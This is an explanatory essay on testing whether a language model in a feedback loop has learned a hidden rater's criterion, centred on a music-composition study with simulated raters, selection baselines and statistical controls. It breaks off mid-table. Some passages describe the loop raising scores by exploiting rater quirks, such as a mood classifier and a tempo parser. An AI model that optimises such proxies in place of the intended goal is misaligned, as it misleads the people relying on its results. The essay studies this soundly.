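# Has a language model learned the criterion it was optimised against? How to test transfer to unseen material

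## What a rising score shows and what it leaves open

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a large body of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. Engineers and researchers often run an LLM in a loop. The model produces a piece of code, a short tune or some other output. A rater scores the output or ranks it against other attempts, the results go back into the prompt, and the model tries again. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) calls this a learning loop and divides its design into choosing where the process starts and choosing what information the model gets at each step. The model's weights, the numerical values set during training, stay fixed while the loop runs, so the model can learn only from the material in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

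Scores in such loops often rise. Sometimes this is because the model has worked out what the rater wants, but a score can also rise when it hasn't. The difference matters once someone applies the result to a new tune or a new rater. Transfer is success on material, inputs or tasks that played no part in the loop.

The rater can be a person, a program or another language model, usually called a judge. It scores each output with a rule called the target function. The experimenter knows this rule but does not show it to the model. The criterion is what the target function rewards, stated so that it ranks any two items, including items that never appeared in the loop. The history is the record of earlier outputs, hypotheses and rankings kept in the prompt. In some loops the model also writes a description, its own account of what the rater seems to reward.

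In *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences*, Hidaka, Imasato and colleagues (2026) had an LLM compose short pieces for simulated raters. They measured the rise in score by the adaptation ratio, which is the percentage of the gap between the starting score and the maximum score closed by the loop. In one run, the score rose from 50.3 out of 100 to 92.6 after a single round, an adaptation ratio of 85.

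### One good output, or the whole order

Let X be the set of all items the model could produce and f the target function. An optimiser needs to find only one item x with a high f(x). To know the criterion, the model must have some way g of valuing items, whether or not it is expressed in words, such that for any x and y in X, g(x) > g(y) exactly when f(x) > f(y). It would be unfair to require more than the correct order, because rankings don't show how much better one item is than another. A rater who doubled every score would give the same feedback.

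The first demand concerns the best of perhaps sixty items, while the second concerns every pair in X, nearly all of which are new to the model. An invented example shows how much these demands can differ. Suppose a rater ranks four melodies, and there are three candidate criteria: the share of upward steps in the top line, the number of opening notes that match C D E F, and having fewer voices (parts that sound at the same time). All the notes lie in one octave, with C the lowest.

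| Melody | Rank in the loop | Top line | Upward steps | Opening notes that match C D E F | Voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | C D E F G A | 5 of 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | second | C D E G A F | 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | third | C D G F A E | 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | fourth | G F E D C D | 1 of 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | not in the loop | D E F G A B | 5 of 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | not in the loop | C D E F E D | 3 of 5 | 4 | 4 |

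The three criteria rank melodies 1 to 4 in the same order. Melody 1 also has the best possible value on all three, so a model that had learned any one of them would produce melody 1 and get full marks. The criteria disagree when melodies 5 and 6 are compared with melody 2, but this comparison comes only after optimisation has finished. A rater who likes rising lines ranks the three melodies 5, 2, 6; one who likes the C D E F opening ranks them 6, 2, 5; and one who likes few voices ranks them 2, 5, 6.

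More rounds may not help, because the model chooses its own evidence. The psychologist Peter Wason gave people the triple 2-4-6 and asked them to find the hidden rule by proposing further triples and hearing whether each one fitted. Many favoured rules like "increasing even numbers" when the rule was any increasing sequence. Proposing 8-10-12 gets a "yes" under both rules, while 3-5-9 gets a "yes" only under the real one. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) had LLMs play similar rule-discovery games and found that the larger the share of tests a model expected to fit its hypothesis, the less likely it was to find the rule. Wrong answers from the model that gave the feedback made almost no difference. This is a correlation across games, but the mechanism is easy to see. A scoring loop should make the problem worse, because an optimiser that writes a melody it expects to rank badly uses up an attempt, whereas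 a "no" in Wason's task carries no penalty.

### Green emeralds and unidentified rewards

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point with emeralds. He defined a thing as grue if it is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the two imply different colours for emeralds first examined after t. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, he preferred "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. This rules out "grue" but helps much less with the melodies, because all three candidates are ordinary ways to describe music. Goodman called a hypothesis nonprojectible when a conflicting one has equal support and neither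 overrides the other.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats this problem mathematically for reward learning, in which an algorithm tries to recover a reward function from demonstrations or comparisons of behaviour. Several reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data. The data are still sufficient for a particular use if any two reward functions that produce the same data also produce the same result in that use. Most kinds of data are enough to work out the best behaviour in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are an exception when outcomes depend on chance, because they rank behaviours without showing how much better one is than another. But if the environment changes and reward depends on where an action leads, a reward function that fits the original data perfectly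 can assign any expected reward to the actions whose consequences have changed.

In the table, handing over melody 1 works despite the ambiguity, but ranking melodies 2, 5 and 6 does not. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the candidates consistent with the data the feasible set, and they propose choosing whatever does best under the worst candidate in it. A tester probably can't narrow the set to one candidate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that when the data are demonstrations, nobody can realistically remove the ambiguity altogether, except perhaps in very narrow domains. A tester can still pick items that the remaining candidates order differently.

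### Rival explanations of the same curve

A score can rise through selection among random variations alone. If a loop keeps its best item so far, its best score cannot fall, whatever the model does. Someone who rolls a die sixty times and writes down the highest number so far also gets a rising curve. To test for this, the experimenter can use a diverse generation baseline, in which the model produces the same number of varied outputs without feedback and only the best one counts. If this baseline does as well as the loop, the feedback was not needed.

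The score may also rise because of the model's existing habits. An LLM asked to improve something already tends towards certain kinds of answer, and the rater may happen to favour them. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026), which used LLMs to tune the settings of machine-learning systems, found that most of the total improvement on every task came in the first round, when there was hardly any feedback to learn from. On one task, which involved a method that combines many decision trees, all the LLM agents settled on similar, conventional settings, with trees five to seven levels deep. None found the unusual depth-eight solution that a standard numerical optimiser reached. Diverse generation also captures the effect of habits, but mixes it with the effect of selection. Measuring habits alone requires a no-information condition, where the model knows nothing about the rater, and the measure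 should be its average attempt instead of its best. Ablation, which means running the loop again with one component removed or falsified, provides a second check. If the score rises just as much with false rankings, the true rankings did not contribute to the improvement.

A score can also rise without the model correctly identifying what raised it. In the run that jumped to 92.6, the rater rewarded rising lines. The model had planned to try repeats and dotted rhythms but wrote a long ascending passage by accident. Hidaka and colleagues report that over the following rounds it inferred that the exact sequence C D E F G A B c had to stay. In another run with the same target function, the model cut five voices to two and introduced a rising line in the same change. It then listed the two voices among the features the rater liked. The possibilities in the columns of the table above are therefore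 realistic. To separate a copied feature from a rule, one can ask the model to predict preferences between pairs of unseen items where the feature favours one item and the criterion favours the other. Generating new pieces is a weaker test, because the model can keep reproducing the feature, and the experimenter has to check how closely the new pieces resemble the old ones.

A quirk of the rater is harder to catch. One run used Music2Emo, a trained model that estimates the mood of a recording, as its rater. The run's "sad" score rose from 28.1 to 88.9 with functional harmony in B-flat major and a steady 4/4 metre. Minor keys and slow tempi, which most listeners would first associate with sadness, played no part in the rise. The model did in a sense learn something about f, but f was a poor stand-in for sadness. A model that has learned only the quirk could pass every test that uses the same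 rater, so only a different judge of the same quality can reveal the problem.

The remaining possibility is that the model has learned a rule that generalises. Such a rule should hold under all the changes just listed, so no single test can establish it. A model may also fail a test because it cannot apply the right rule, even though it has learned it. A positive control, in which the experimenter tells the model the true criterion and gives it the same test, shows whether the model could have passed.

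These explanations can all apply to the same run. The first jump in the score may come from a lucky draw, the next few points from habit, and the rest from a partly correct rule.

### Four achievements that come apart

"The model learned what the rater likes" can mean that the model produced a good output during optimisation, can predict which of two items the rater will prefer, can produce good outputs for new inputs, or can state the rule. These tend to occur together in people, but there is a good deal of evidence that they do not in language models.

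A model's ability to produce good answers is not a safe guide to its ability to judge them, or vice versa. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On 10 of them, at least one model beat people at writing an answer but did worse than people at picking the right answer from a list. GPT-4 chose the correct summary of a text every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Those models are now old, and *UQ* (2025) found what looks like the reverse on hard questions, where the ability to check candidate answers grew faster than the ability to produce them. The two findings are compatible because the earlier paper compares models with people, while *UQ* compares a model's checking with its own answering. *UQ* also found that when models come from different families, the better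 answerer is not always the better checker.

A correctly stated rule is no safer as evidence that a model has learned the criterion. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misjudged whether an example fitted the concept in a little over a quarter of cases, where guessing would get half wrong. It also failed 40% of the tasks that asked it to write or edit an example. A well-designed experiment separates stating a rule from applying it. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a version of Wason's task for LLMs, the model gets feedback on the triples it proposes but not on the rules it announces, so it cannot find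 the rule by trying different wordings until one is accepted.

An improvement may carry over to new inputs only in part. *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (2026) used a loop to improve the written rules by which an LLM marks answers, one exam question at a time, and then applied each set of rules to the other questions. Between 62% and 76% of these transfers beat the unimproved starting rules. Far fewer did as well as rules learned on the question itself, at 3% when the starting rules gave little structure and 27% when they gave a lot. The least structured starting rules tended to produce the best marking on the original question but the rules that transferred worst, which is some reason to be wary of the most impressive score curves.

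A model whose predictions match its own productions may still not have learned the criterion, because it can be consistent about the wrong rule. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models which applied concepts more consistently across generating and evaluating also reproduced more of a set of known clinical mistakes. Similarly, a model that had learned "few voices" would write single-voice melodies and prefer them in every comparison, but the rater who cares about rising lines would still disagree with it about melodies 2 and 5.

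### Whether production counts as understanding

One reasonable view is that reliable production is already a kind of knowledge. A cook who always seasons a dish to a guest's liking knows something about the guest's taste even if she cannot explain it, and people follow many rules that they cannot state. Richard Feynman's line "What I cannot create, I do not understand", which opens *The Generative AI Paradox*, is weaker support because, taken strictly, it makes creation necessary for understanding without implying that it is enough. For a client who only wants the dish or the tune, the result of Skalse and colleagues also supports this view, because if every criterion in the feasible set leads to the same output, the client has no reason to choose among them.

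The opposing view starts from Mancoridis and colleagues' definition of understanding a concept as having an interpretation that agrees with the correct one in every relevant case. They explain that a short exam is normally enough for people because human misunderstandings are few and follow patterns, so a few well-chosen questions rule them out. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, the same questions prove much less, and the model has to be tested on material chosen to expose the mistakes it is likely to make.

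Much of this dispute depends on what "reliable" means. If it covers new guests' orders and new ingredients, the first view already requires a fair amount of transfer. The two sides then differ only over a model that keeps pleasing the rater on new material but cannot tell which of two other pieces the rater would prefer. Because a criterion is defined as something that orders any two items, such a model lacks the criterion. It can still produce work the rater likes, which for many purposes is what people wanted.

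## Setting up the test: a hidden rater and material held back

To tell these achievements apart, an experimenter needs a rater with an exact rule and some material held back from the loop for a later test. Hidaka and colleagues designed their music experiment to provide both. The design would also work with other material, such as poems marked against a hidden rubric, but a short program can measure a tune's pitch, speed and length without dispute.

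### One round of the loop

Each run starts from an existing song in ABC notation, a text format that writes notes as letters and puts the key, metre and tempo in header lines. The model reads the song and writes three hypotheses about changes that might please the rater or reveal more about what the rater values. It may propose a change that could lower the score if testing it would be informative, which partly offsets an optimiser's tendency to test only changes likely to score well. The model then composes one piece from each hypothesis. The rater ranks the three new pieces together with the best piece so far, called the reference, and gives no explanation. The top-ranked piece becomes the reference for the next round, and a new piece that ties with the reference replaces it.

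The hypotheses, pieces and ranking go into the history. After every fifth round, the model reads the history and writes a description of the rater's criteria, which goes into the prompt from then on. The instructions tell the model to study the notation as well as its hypotheses, which is sensible because a piece often differs from the reference in ways the hypothesis didn't mention. Once the history reaches ten rounds, the program deletes the oldest five. What the model learned from those rounds then remains only in the description and in any features the current reference has kept from them.

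A run lasts 20 rounds and produces 60 new pieces. Each round compares four pieces, which makes six pairs, so a run gives 120 direct comparisons out of the 1,830 possible pairs among the 61 pieces. Other comparisons can be inferred by transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), but many cannot. Ranks are relative to the round, so a piece that comes last in round 15 may be much better than one that came first in round 2, and the model has to infer this from the chain of references.

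The model was gpt-oss-120b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has about 117 billion parameters and three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. Its weights are public, so other researchers can run the same version. Hidaka and colleagues used the low setting because in early trials the model more often broke the rules of ABC notation or failed to return all three hypotheses at the higher settings.

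Where the model failed to find a rule, a stronger model or a higher setting might have found it. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI reports 50.4% for the low setting and 92.5% for the high one, without tools. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the scores are closer, at 85.9% and 90.0%. Working out a rule from a series of rankings is probably more like AIME than MMLU.

The songs came from the OpenScore Lieder Corpus, a public collection of art songs. A program selected 60 that lasted between 10 and 100 seconds and had at least 50 notes. Thirty served as starting pieces, and the other thirty were held back from every loop. The model may well have seen some of the held-back songs in training, but this matters less than it would in an ordinary exam, because knowing a song doesn't reveal how a rater with an arbitrary rule would rank it. A more serious limit is that both halves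 come from the same collection and passed the same filter, so success on the held-back songs would show transfer only to new songs of a similar kind. Testing transfer to jazz or drum patterns would need different material.

### Sixteen raters

The raters are 16 target functions. Each gives a piece a score from 0 to 100, and the model receives only the resulting rankings. The experiment used 30 starting pieces for each rater, which gave 480 runs and 28,800 new pieces. In the table, C4 is middle C, C2 is two octaves below it, and BPM means beats per minute.

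| Feature | What earns 100 | How the score falls |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch range | every note in C5–B5; every note in C2–B2 | with distance in octaves, averaged over notes |
| Single pitch | every note G4; every note B6 | with distance in semitones, averaged over notes |
| Contour | top line always rises; always falls | share of moves in the right direction |
| Tempo | 150 BPM; 30 BPM | with distance in BPM |
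| Duration | 60 seconds; 5 seconds | with distance in seconds |
| Scale | only notes of A Locrian; only notes of B major | share of notes in the scale |
| Mood | Music2Emo gives "sad" a probability of 1 | the probability times 100 |
| Combinations | C5–B5 and sad; C2–B2 and rising; rising and 150 BPM | the two scores multiplied, then the square root |

The combinations penalise a low score on either part. A piece that scores 100 on contour and 25 on tempo gets 50, whereas an ordinary average would give it 62.5.

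For the rising contour, a program follows the highest note sounding at each moment and records it whenever it changes. If A is the number of upward moves and D the number of downward moves, then

score = 100 × A / (A + D).

Melody 2 in the earlier table goes up four times and down once, so it would score 80. A full score requires a top line that never falls, but a piece that keeps rising soon runs out of higher notes. One way to avoid this is to write very few notes. The run that reached 100 used one melody note and one chord per bar, each followed by a rest.

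For the 150 BPM tempo, the program reads the tempo T from the header and computes

score = 100 × exp(−0.025 × |T − 150|),

where exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. A piece 5 BPM off the target scores about 88 and one 20 BPM off scores about 61. The model could get full marks by changing a single line of text, so any difficulty here lies in finding out what the rater wants and hardly at all in carrying it out. There is a catch in how the program reads the tempo, though. When a piece has several tempo markings, the program averages them without regard to how long each one lasts. A short passage marked 150 can therefore raise the score of a slow piece, and a model that concluded "local changes of tempo help" would be closer to the truth about this rater than the function's name suggests.

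For the C2–B2 range, let d be a note's distance in octaves from the nearest edge of the range, or zero if the note lies inside it. The score is

the average over all notes of 100 × exp(−0.1 × d).

### The adaptation ratio

Starting pieces differ a good deal in how well they already suit a rater, so raw gains are hard to compare, which is the reason for using the adaptation ratio. If v₀ is the score of the starting piece and vₜ the score of the reference after round t, then

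adaptation ratio = 100 × (vₜ − v₀) / (100 − v₀).

One run with the 150 BPM rater began at 13.9 and reached 47.2 after the first round, 55.8 by round 10 and 67.0 by round 17. It gained 53.1 of a possible 86.1 points, a ratio of about 62%. Inverting the formula gives an average tempo marking of about 71 BPM at the start and about 134 BPM at the end.

Over all 480 runs the mean adaptation ratio was 25.25 after round 1, 46.43 after round 10 and 51.75 after round 20. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 at the end. Scores for the rising contour and the C5–B5 range rose sharply in the early rounds, while scores for the two tempo raters improved little.

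The model wrote its first three pieces after seeing the starting song but no rankings, and the rater then picked the best of four. Nearly half of the final improvement (25.25 of 51.75 points) therefore came from selection among the model's unguided attempts. Only the remaining 26.5 points could reflect learning from feedback, and they also include the effect of choosing from more attempts. The baseline without feedback did better on average than the loop.

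### How the scale changes the picture

The three formulas use different units. The C2–B2 function counts octaves, so a note three octaves away still scores about 74 (100 × exp(−0.3)). The G4 function has the same decay rate but counts semitones, so a note three octaves away scores less than 3. Even the highest note that MIDI (the standard digital format for notes) can represent scores about 51 on the C2–B2 function. Every piece that contains notes therefore scores between about 51 and 100 on that function, and ordinary songs fall within a much narrower band.

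Differences on this function therefore look small. Lowering every note of a melody near middle C by a semitone raises its score by only about three-quarters of a point. Someone comparing that with a ten-point gain on another function might dismiss it, although it could represent a consistent change to the whole piece.

Dividing by the possible gain corrects for a narrow range but not for the shape of the curve. Hidaka and colleagues gave tempo a gentler decay rate than the other distance-based functions, 0.025 instead of 0.1, because at the steeper rate a difference of 5 BPM, which listeners barely notice, would have lowered the score by 39 points. The choice is reasonable, but it greatly affects the results. At the steeper rate, with the same music and the same rankings given to the model, the run that went from 13.9 to 67.0 would have gone from nearly 0 to about 20, and its adaptation ratio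 would have been 20% instead of 62%.

So a ratio of 60 for one rater and 40 for another doesn't show that the model understood the first rater better. Comparisons between conditions are much safer when the rater stays the same. The overall mean of 51.75 summarises this set of functions with these decay rates, and I would not read it as a general measure of how well the model learns.

### Rankings, scores or reasons

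The experimenter also has to decide what the rater tells the model. Four pieces can come in 24 different orders, so a ranking of four carries at most log₂(24), or about 4.6 bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019) uses the same reasoning for rankings of any length. Hidaka and colleagues' program also marks ties, which raises the limit to about 6.2 bits, but a ranking usually carries less because some orders are much more likely than others. Late in a run, the reference tends to stay on top. If it is certain to stay there, the order of the other three pieces carries at most 2.6 bits.

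A model given the list of sixteen raters would need only four bits to identify the right one. The model in this test had no list, so it had to generate the criterion "the share of upward moves in the top line" before any ranking could support it.

The loop comes from an earlier method, *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), in which an LLM wrote reward functions, the formulas used to score a simulated robot's behaviour during training. The LLM wrote six per round for five rounds, and each time the rater watched videos of the resulting robots and picked the best and the worst. That choice has 30 possible outcomes, or about 4.9 bits, so the feedback was nearly as sparse as in the music experiment. But the LLM also had much more information, because it was given a description of the task in words and, after each round, numbers showing how the parts of its reward functions had behaved during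 training. Hidaka and colleagues added the hypotheses and the written description to the loop. They also removed both kinds of extra information, so a rising score in their loop is better evidence that the model can use rankings.

Scores would give more information than rankings, and a simulated rater could provide them with no extra effort, but they are less attractive when the raters are people. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave online workers seven tasks in which they either estimated a number for each item or said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the estimates into comparisons. In all seven tasks, the direct comparisons had fewer errors and took less time. For distances between cities, 17% of the direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of those derived from estimates. For ratings of advertising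 slogans, the gap was much smaller, at 29% against 31%, and "error" meant disagreement between workers because there was no correct answer.

Withholding scores may also reduce performance only modestly. Across nine tasks, Yu and colleagues' method performed about as well as Eureka, a similar system that shows the LLM each robot's task score. Their LLM still received the training numbers, though, so this doesn't show that rankings alone would have been enough.

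Written reasons carry even more information. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes preferences between pairs as containing much less information than long written feedback. In a molecule-design experiment in *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025), an LLM that received written feedback on each comparison reached an average score of 9.908 over six protein targets. When it learned only whether the new molecule beat the previous one, the average was 8.168, barely above the 8.127 it reached with no feedback. But nearly half of the total gap between written and yes-or-no feedback came from one protein, and the written feedback included chemical measurements and comparisons with known compounds, which few human raters could supply.

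A rater who gives reasons may reveal the criterion that the model is supposed to infer. If the rater writes "I prefer this one because the tune keeps rising", the model's later success would show only that it can follow instructions. Hidaka and colleagues objected to reasons on different grounds, citing psychological research suggesting that people often can't observe how they reach a judgement and make up a plausible explanation afterwards, and that analysing one's reasons can change what one pays attention to. Rankings avoid both problems but make the model's task much harder.

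### What a simulated rater can and cannot stand in for

A simulated rater is useful mainly because its formula determines which of any two held-back songs it prefers, so the experimenter can check the model's predictions without asking anyone. If a model and a human listener disagree about two songs, the model may have misjudged the listener's taste, or the listener may have chosen carelessly. With a formula, only the first is possible. The experimenter can also rerun part of a loop without one component, knowing that the rater hasn't changed. The full experiment needed 9,600 rankings, and Hidaka and colleagues note that even the twenty in a single run might tire a person.

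The most obvious thing these raters leave out is whether the music is good. The rising-contour rater gives full marks to a sparse scale that few people would want to hear again. An example from Yu and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They wanted a simulated humanoid to jump like a person, but the most common result was a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. A formula that measured only height off the ground would probably have rewarded that jump. A volunteer instead chose a robot that tried to use both legs but never left the ground, and a few rounds later the robots were bending both legs and jumping in a more human way. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the final result to one produced without feedback.

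Human taste also shifts. Flexer, Lallai and Rašl (2021) asked people to judge how similar pieces of music were, then repeated the test two weeks later. The participants agreed with their own earlier judgements more than with other people's, which is some support for learning one listener's taste at a time. But their mood affected how consistent they were. Such inconsistency limits how often even a perfect description of someone's taste could predict their choices.

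Simulated raters needn't be consistent. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, also replaced people with programs because human input would have been too slow and expensive, but they built a range of human irrationalities into the programs. Hidaka and colleagues could have made their raters occasionally swap two neighbouring ranks. They would still have had the answer key, and they could have measured how much noise the loop tolerates.

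Yu and colleagues argue that a method which fails with noise-free simulated raters is unlikely to work with people, because raters without noise are the easier case. In their trials, results with human raters were similar to or slightly worse than those with simulated raters. The argument is sound as far as noise goes, but the simulated raters' criteria may be harder to guess than people's. Hardly anyone wants a song in which every note is B6, so an LLM trained on human writing is unlikely to guess that criterion. It could much more easily guess that a listener likes gentle waltzes, even though that listener's ratings would be less consistent.

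## Choosing a baseline: how much improvement needs no learning

The loop built by Hidaka and colleagues keeps its best piece, so its best score can't fall, just as the highest roll so far can't fall as you keep rolling a die. In *On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove the stronger result that an LLM optimiser that keeps its best solutions in the prompt will eventually find the best possible one. Their proof needs only that the optimiser never discards its best solution and always has some chance, however small, of moving to an optimal one. A program that picked solutions at random could meet both conditions, so the theorem doesn't show that the model learns anything.

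Selection also explains why such curves tend to climb steeply and then flatten. If the outputs are independent draws, each of the first n is equally likely to be the highest, so the nth sets a new record with probability 1/n. Sixty draws therefore produce about 4.7 records on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/60), most of them early.

### The best of sixty draws

How high should the best of 60 be? Suppose that the scores of pieces written without feedback follow a normal distribution. The chance that one piece scores no more than z standard deviations above the mean is Φ(z), the area under the bell curve to the left of z. The chance that all 60 do is Φ(z)⁶⁰. Setting this to one half gives

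Φ(z) = 0.5^(1/60) ≈ 0.9885, so z ≈ 2.27.

The average best score is slightly higher, about 2.32 standard deviations above the mean, because the best of 60 is occasionally very high. The best score lies between 1.7 and 3.1 standard deviations above the mean in nine sets out of ten. Extra draws soon stop helping much, and doubling the number to 120 adds only about a quarter of a standard deviation to the average best score.

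The same calculation gives 0.85 for three draws and 2.04 for thirty. Selection alone would therefore achieve about 36% of its final gain after one round of the music experiment and 88% after ten. The real loop achieved 49% and 90% of its final gain at the same points. These percentages are close enough that the shape of the curve is very weak evidence of whether the model was learning.

What selection can achieve depends on how far the target lies from the model's usual output. If the target is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, each draw has a 6.7% chance of reaching it, and 60 draws have a 98% chance of reaching it at least once. A loop that reaches this target therefore provides almost no evidence of learning. If the target is 5 standard deviations above the mean, about one draw in 3.5 million reaches it, or one set of 60 draws in about 58,000. Independent sampling would almost never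 reach this target, so a loop that does has probably done more than select. But selection alone can raise a score from the mean by 2.3 standard deviations, which is 46% of the distance, so even with this target an adaptation ratio of 46 requires no learning.

Real scores are not normally distributed, partly because they stop at 100. If a full score were 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, a normal curve would put 7% of pieces above the maximum. The scoring formulas also skew the distribution. Suppose the model's pieces last 40 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and the target is 60 seconds. Even if the lengths are normally distributed, the duration formula gives scores with a mean and standard deviation of about 20 each. A full score is then four standard deviations above the mean, and the normal calculation predicts a best score of about 66 in a set of 60 pieces.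 But about half of all such sets would contain a piece that scores above 90, because a piece only has to come within about a second of the target to do so. The normal calculation is good for a first guess, but an experimenter who wants a baseline has to generate the pieces and score them.

### The loop against diverse generation

Hidaka and colleagues did this for each of their 30 starting songs. The same model wrote 60 pieces one after another. Its prompt contained the starting song, up to 30 of its most recent pieces and an instruction to write something meaningfully different from all of them. The model saw no rankings and wrote no hypotheses or descriptions. Each of the 16 raters then scored all 1,800 pieces. The result was the best of each set of 60, or the starting song if that scored higher.

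The estimated mean adaptation ratio was 62.06 for diverse generation and 10.31 points lower for the loop, with a 95% interval from 7.60 to 13.02 points lower. These estimates come from a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows average ratios to differ between songs and between raters. But the model assumes that the loop makes the same difference for every rater, which it clearly did not. The interval is therefore reasonable for these 16 raters but probably too narrow for a new set.

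The loop did significantly better than diverse generation for only two of the 16 raters. Its mean adaptation ratio was 13.76 points higher for the C2–B2 range and 15.45 points higher for a rising contour combined with a tempo of 150 BPM. Hidaka and colleagues tested only whether the loop did better for each rater, so their tests could not show that it did worse for any of the other 14. But because it averaged 10.31 points lower over all 16 raters, it must have trailed by about 14 points on average over those 14.

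A plausible explanation for the two successes is that the loop's gains can add up. The loop edits its best piece so far, whereas diverse generation returns to the same starting song each time. A model that lowers a piece by an octave can lower the result by another octave in the next round, but it is much less likely to reach the C2–B2 range in a single rewrite.

But gains can add up without any understanding of the criterion. Suppose a model makes three random edits per round, and each changes the score by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the rater keeps the best of the three edited versions and the old piece, the expected gain is about 0.89s per round, or 17.8s over 20 rounds. If s is a quarter of the standard deviation among independently written pieces, the score rises by about 4.4 of those larger standard deviations, nearly twice the gain expected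 from choosing the best of 60 independent pieces. This estimate is optimistic because improvements usually become harder to find as the score rises. Still, random edits and an accurate rater could beat diverse generation on a distant target, so even the two successes are weak evidence that the model inferred the rule.

### How far the target is from the model's habits

Hidaka and colleagues measured distance by what they call target atypicality, which is how many standard deviations a score of 100 lay above a rater's mean score on the 1,800 diverse pieces. They used this to predict the loop's adaptation ratio. Raters one standard deviation more atypical than the average of the 16 had ratios 11.51 points lower, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 21 points. The interval is wide because the 480 runs included only 16 different values of atypicality.

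Atypicality left much of the variation unexplained. After the model accounted for it, the standard deviation between raters was still about 19 points, compared with only 2.6 between starting songs. The measure itself may be partly responsible. In the example with 60-second pieces, a full score was four standard deviations away, yet sampling came close to it half the time. The idea that the loop helps with rare targets also has an exception. A piece in which every note is B6 must be very rare in the model's ordinary output, but the loop had no significant advantage for this target.

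The most puzzling case is the difference between rising and falling contour. The two had similar atypicality, but the loop did better with rising contour than the regression predicted and worse with falling contour. The formulas can't account for this, because playing a piece backwards turns rising lines into falling ones. Every piece that suits one rater therefore has a reversed version that suits the other equally well, and both targets would be equally hard for a search that treated all pieces alike.

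The model itself is probably the cause. Hidaka and colleagues suggest that some musical ideas may be easier for it to come up with or to write in ABC notation. In both of the rising-contour runs they examined closely, ascending lines appeared while the model was simplifying the notes. If the model tends to write an upward scale when it simplifies a piece, that would help with one rater and hurt with the other. The 1,800 diverse pieces might not reveal this habit, because the model was prompted to write varied pieces, not to improve an earlier one.

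### Whether the comparison was fair

Both conditions involved 61 pieces, but the rater ranked four at a time in the loop and chose once from all 61 in the baseline. With an exact rater, ranking in small groups doesn't put the loop at a disadvantage, because the best piece always ranks first and stays on as the reference. The final reference is therefore the best of all 61 pieces, as it would be after a single choice.

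With human raters, the baseline might even need fewer comparisons than the loop. Finding the best of 61 pieces takes 60 pairwise comparisons, as in a knockout tournament. Putting four pieces in order can take five comparisons, so 20 rounds of the loop can take 100. The extra comparisons do give the loop a record of the listener's preferences, which the baseline lacks and which might be useful later.

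The important difference is in the prompts. In the loop, the model was told to change the current best piece, drastically if it chose, while in the baseline it was told to write varied pieces. Similar pieces tend to get similar scores, so having many of them raises the best score by less. If the scores of 60 pieces have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the best of them is on average only 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, about as good as the best of 12 independent pieces. The baseline was probably more varied and harder to beat than 60 separate answers to the same prompt would have been, because the model could see its recent pieces and had to avoid repeating them.

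The comparison is fair for someone deciding how to spend 60 attempts, and for 14 of these 16 raters the results give no reason to prefer the loop. The comparison is less informative about whether the rankings helped, because the loop differed from the baseline in several ways at once. Without feedback, a loop restricted to edits might have reached a ratio of only 30. True rankings would then have added more than 20 points, and the loop would still have scored below diverse generation.

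Running the same loop with shuffled rankings would be more informative, because it would keep the prompts and the editing and remove only the information about what the rater liked. The experimenter would have to decide whether to use the shuffled ranking to choose the next reference too. If so, the control removes the accumulation of gains as well as the information in the history. Hidaka and colleagues didn't report such a control. In related experiments, *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) found that models choosing scientific experiments did not use the true feedback, but *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) found that reassigning scores among earlier attempts did change an LLM's next proposal.

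### Language models against random and classical search

The music study used one model at a low reasoning setting, so its result might not hold elsewhere. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes a much broader comparison, covering 77 tasks in black-box optimisation, which means searching for a high score without seeing the formula behind it. Every method started with the same observations and had the same number of further evaluations, between 25 and 200 depending on the type of task. The model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read the earlier results and proposed the next candidate directly. In a second setup, it could also write and run code to analyse those results.

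One rival, GP-BO, fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next candidate. Another, TuRBO, does something similar within a region that it keeps adjusting. A third, CMA-ES, draws candidates from a normal distribution, which it shifts and reshapes towards better scores. In the table, higher values are better and the maximum is 1.

| Method | Anonymous functions | Machine-learning settings | Database settings | Chip layout |
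|---|---|---|---|---|
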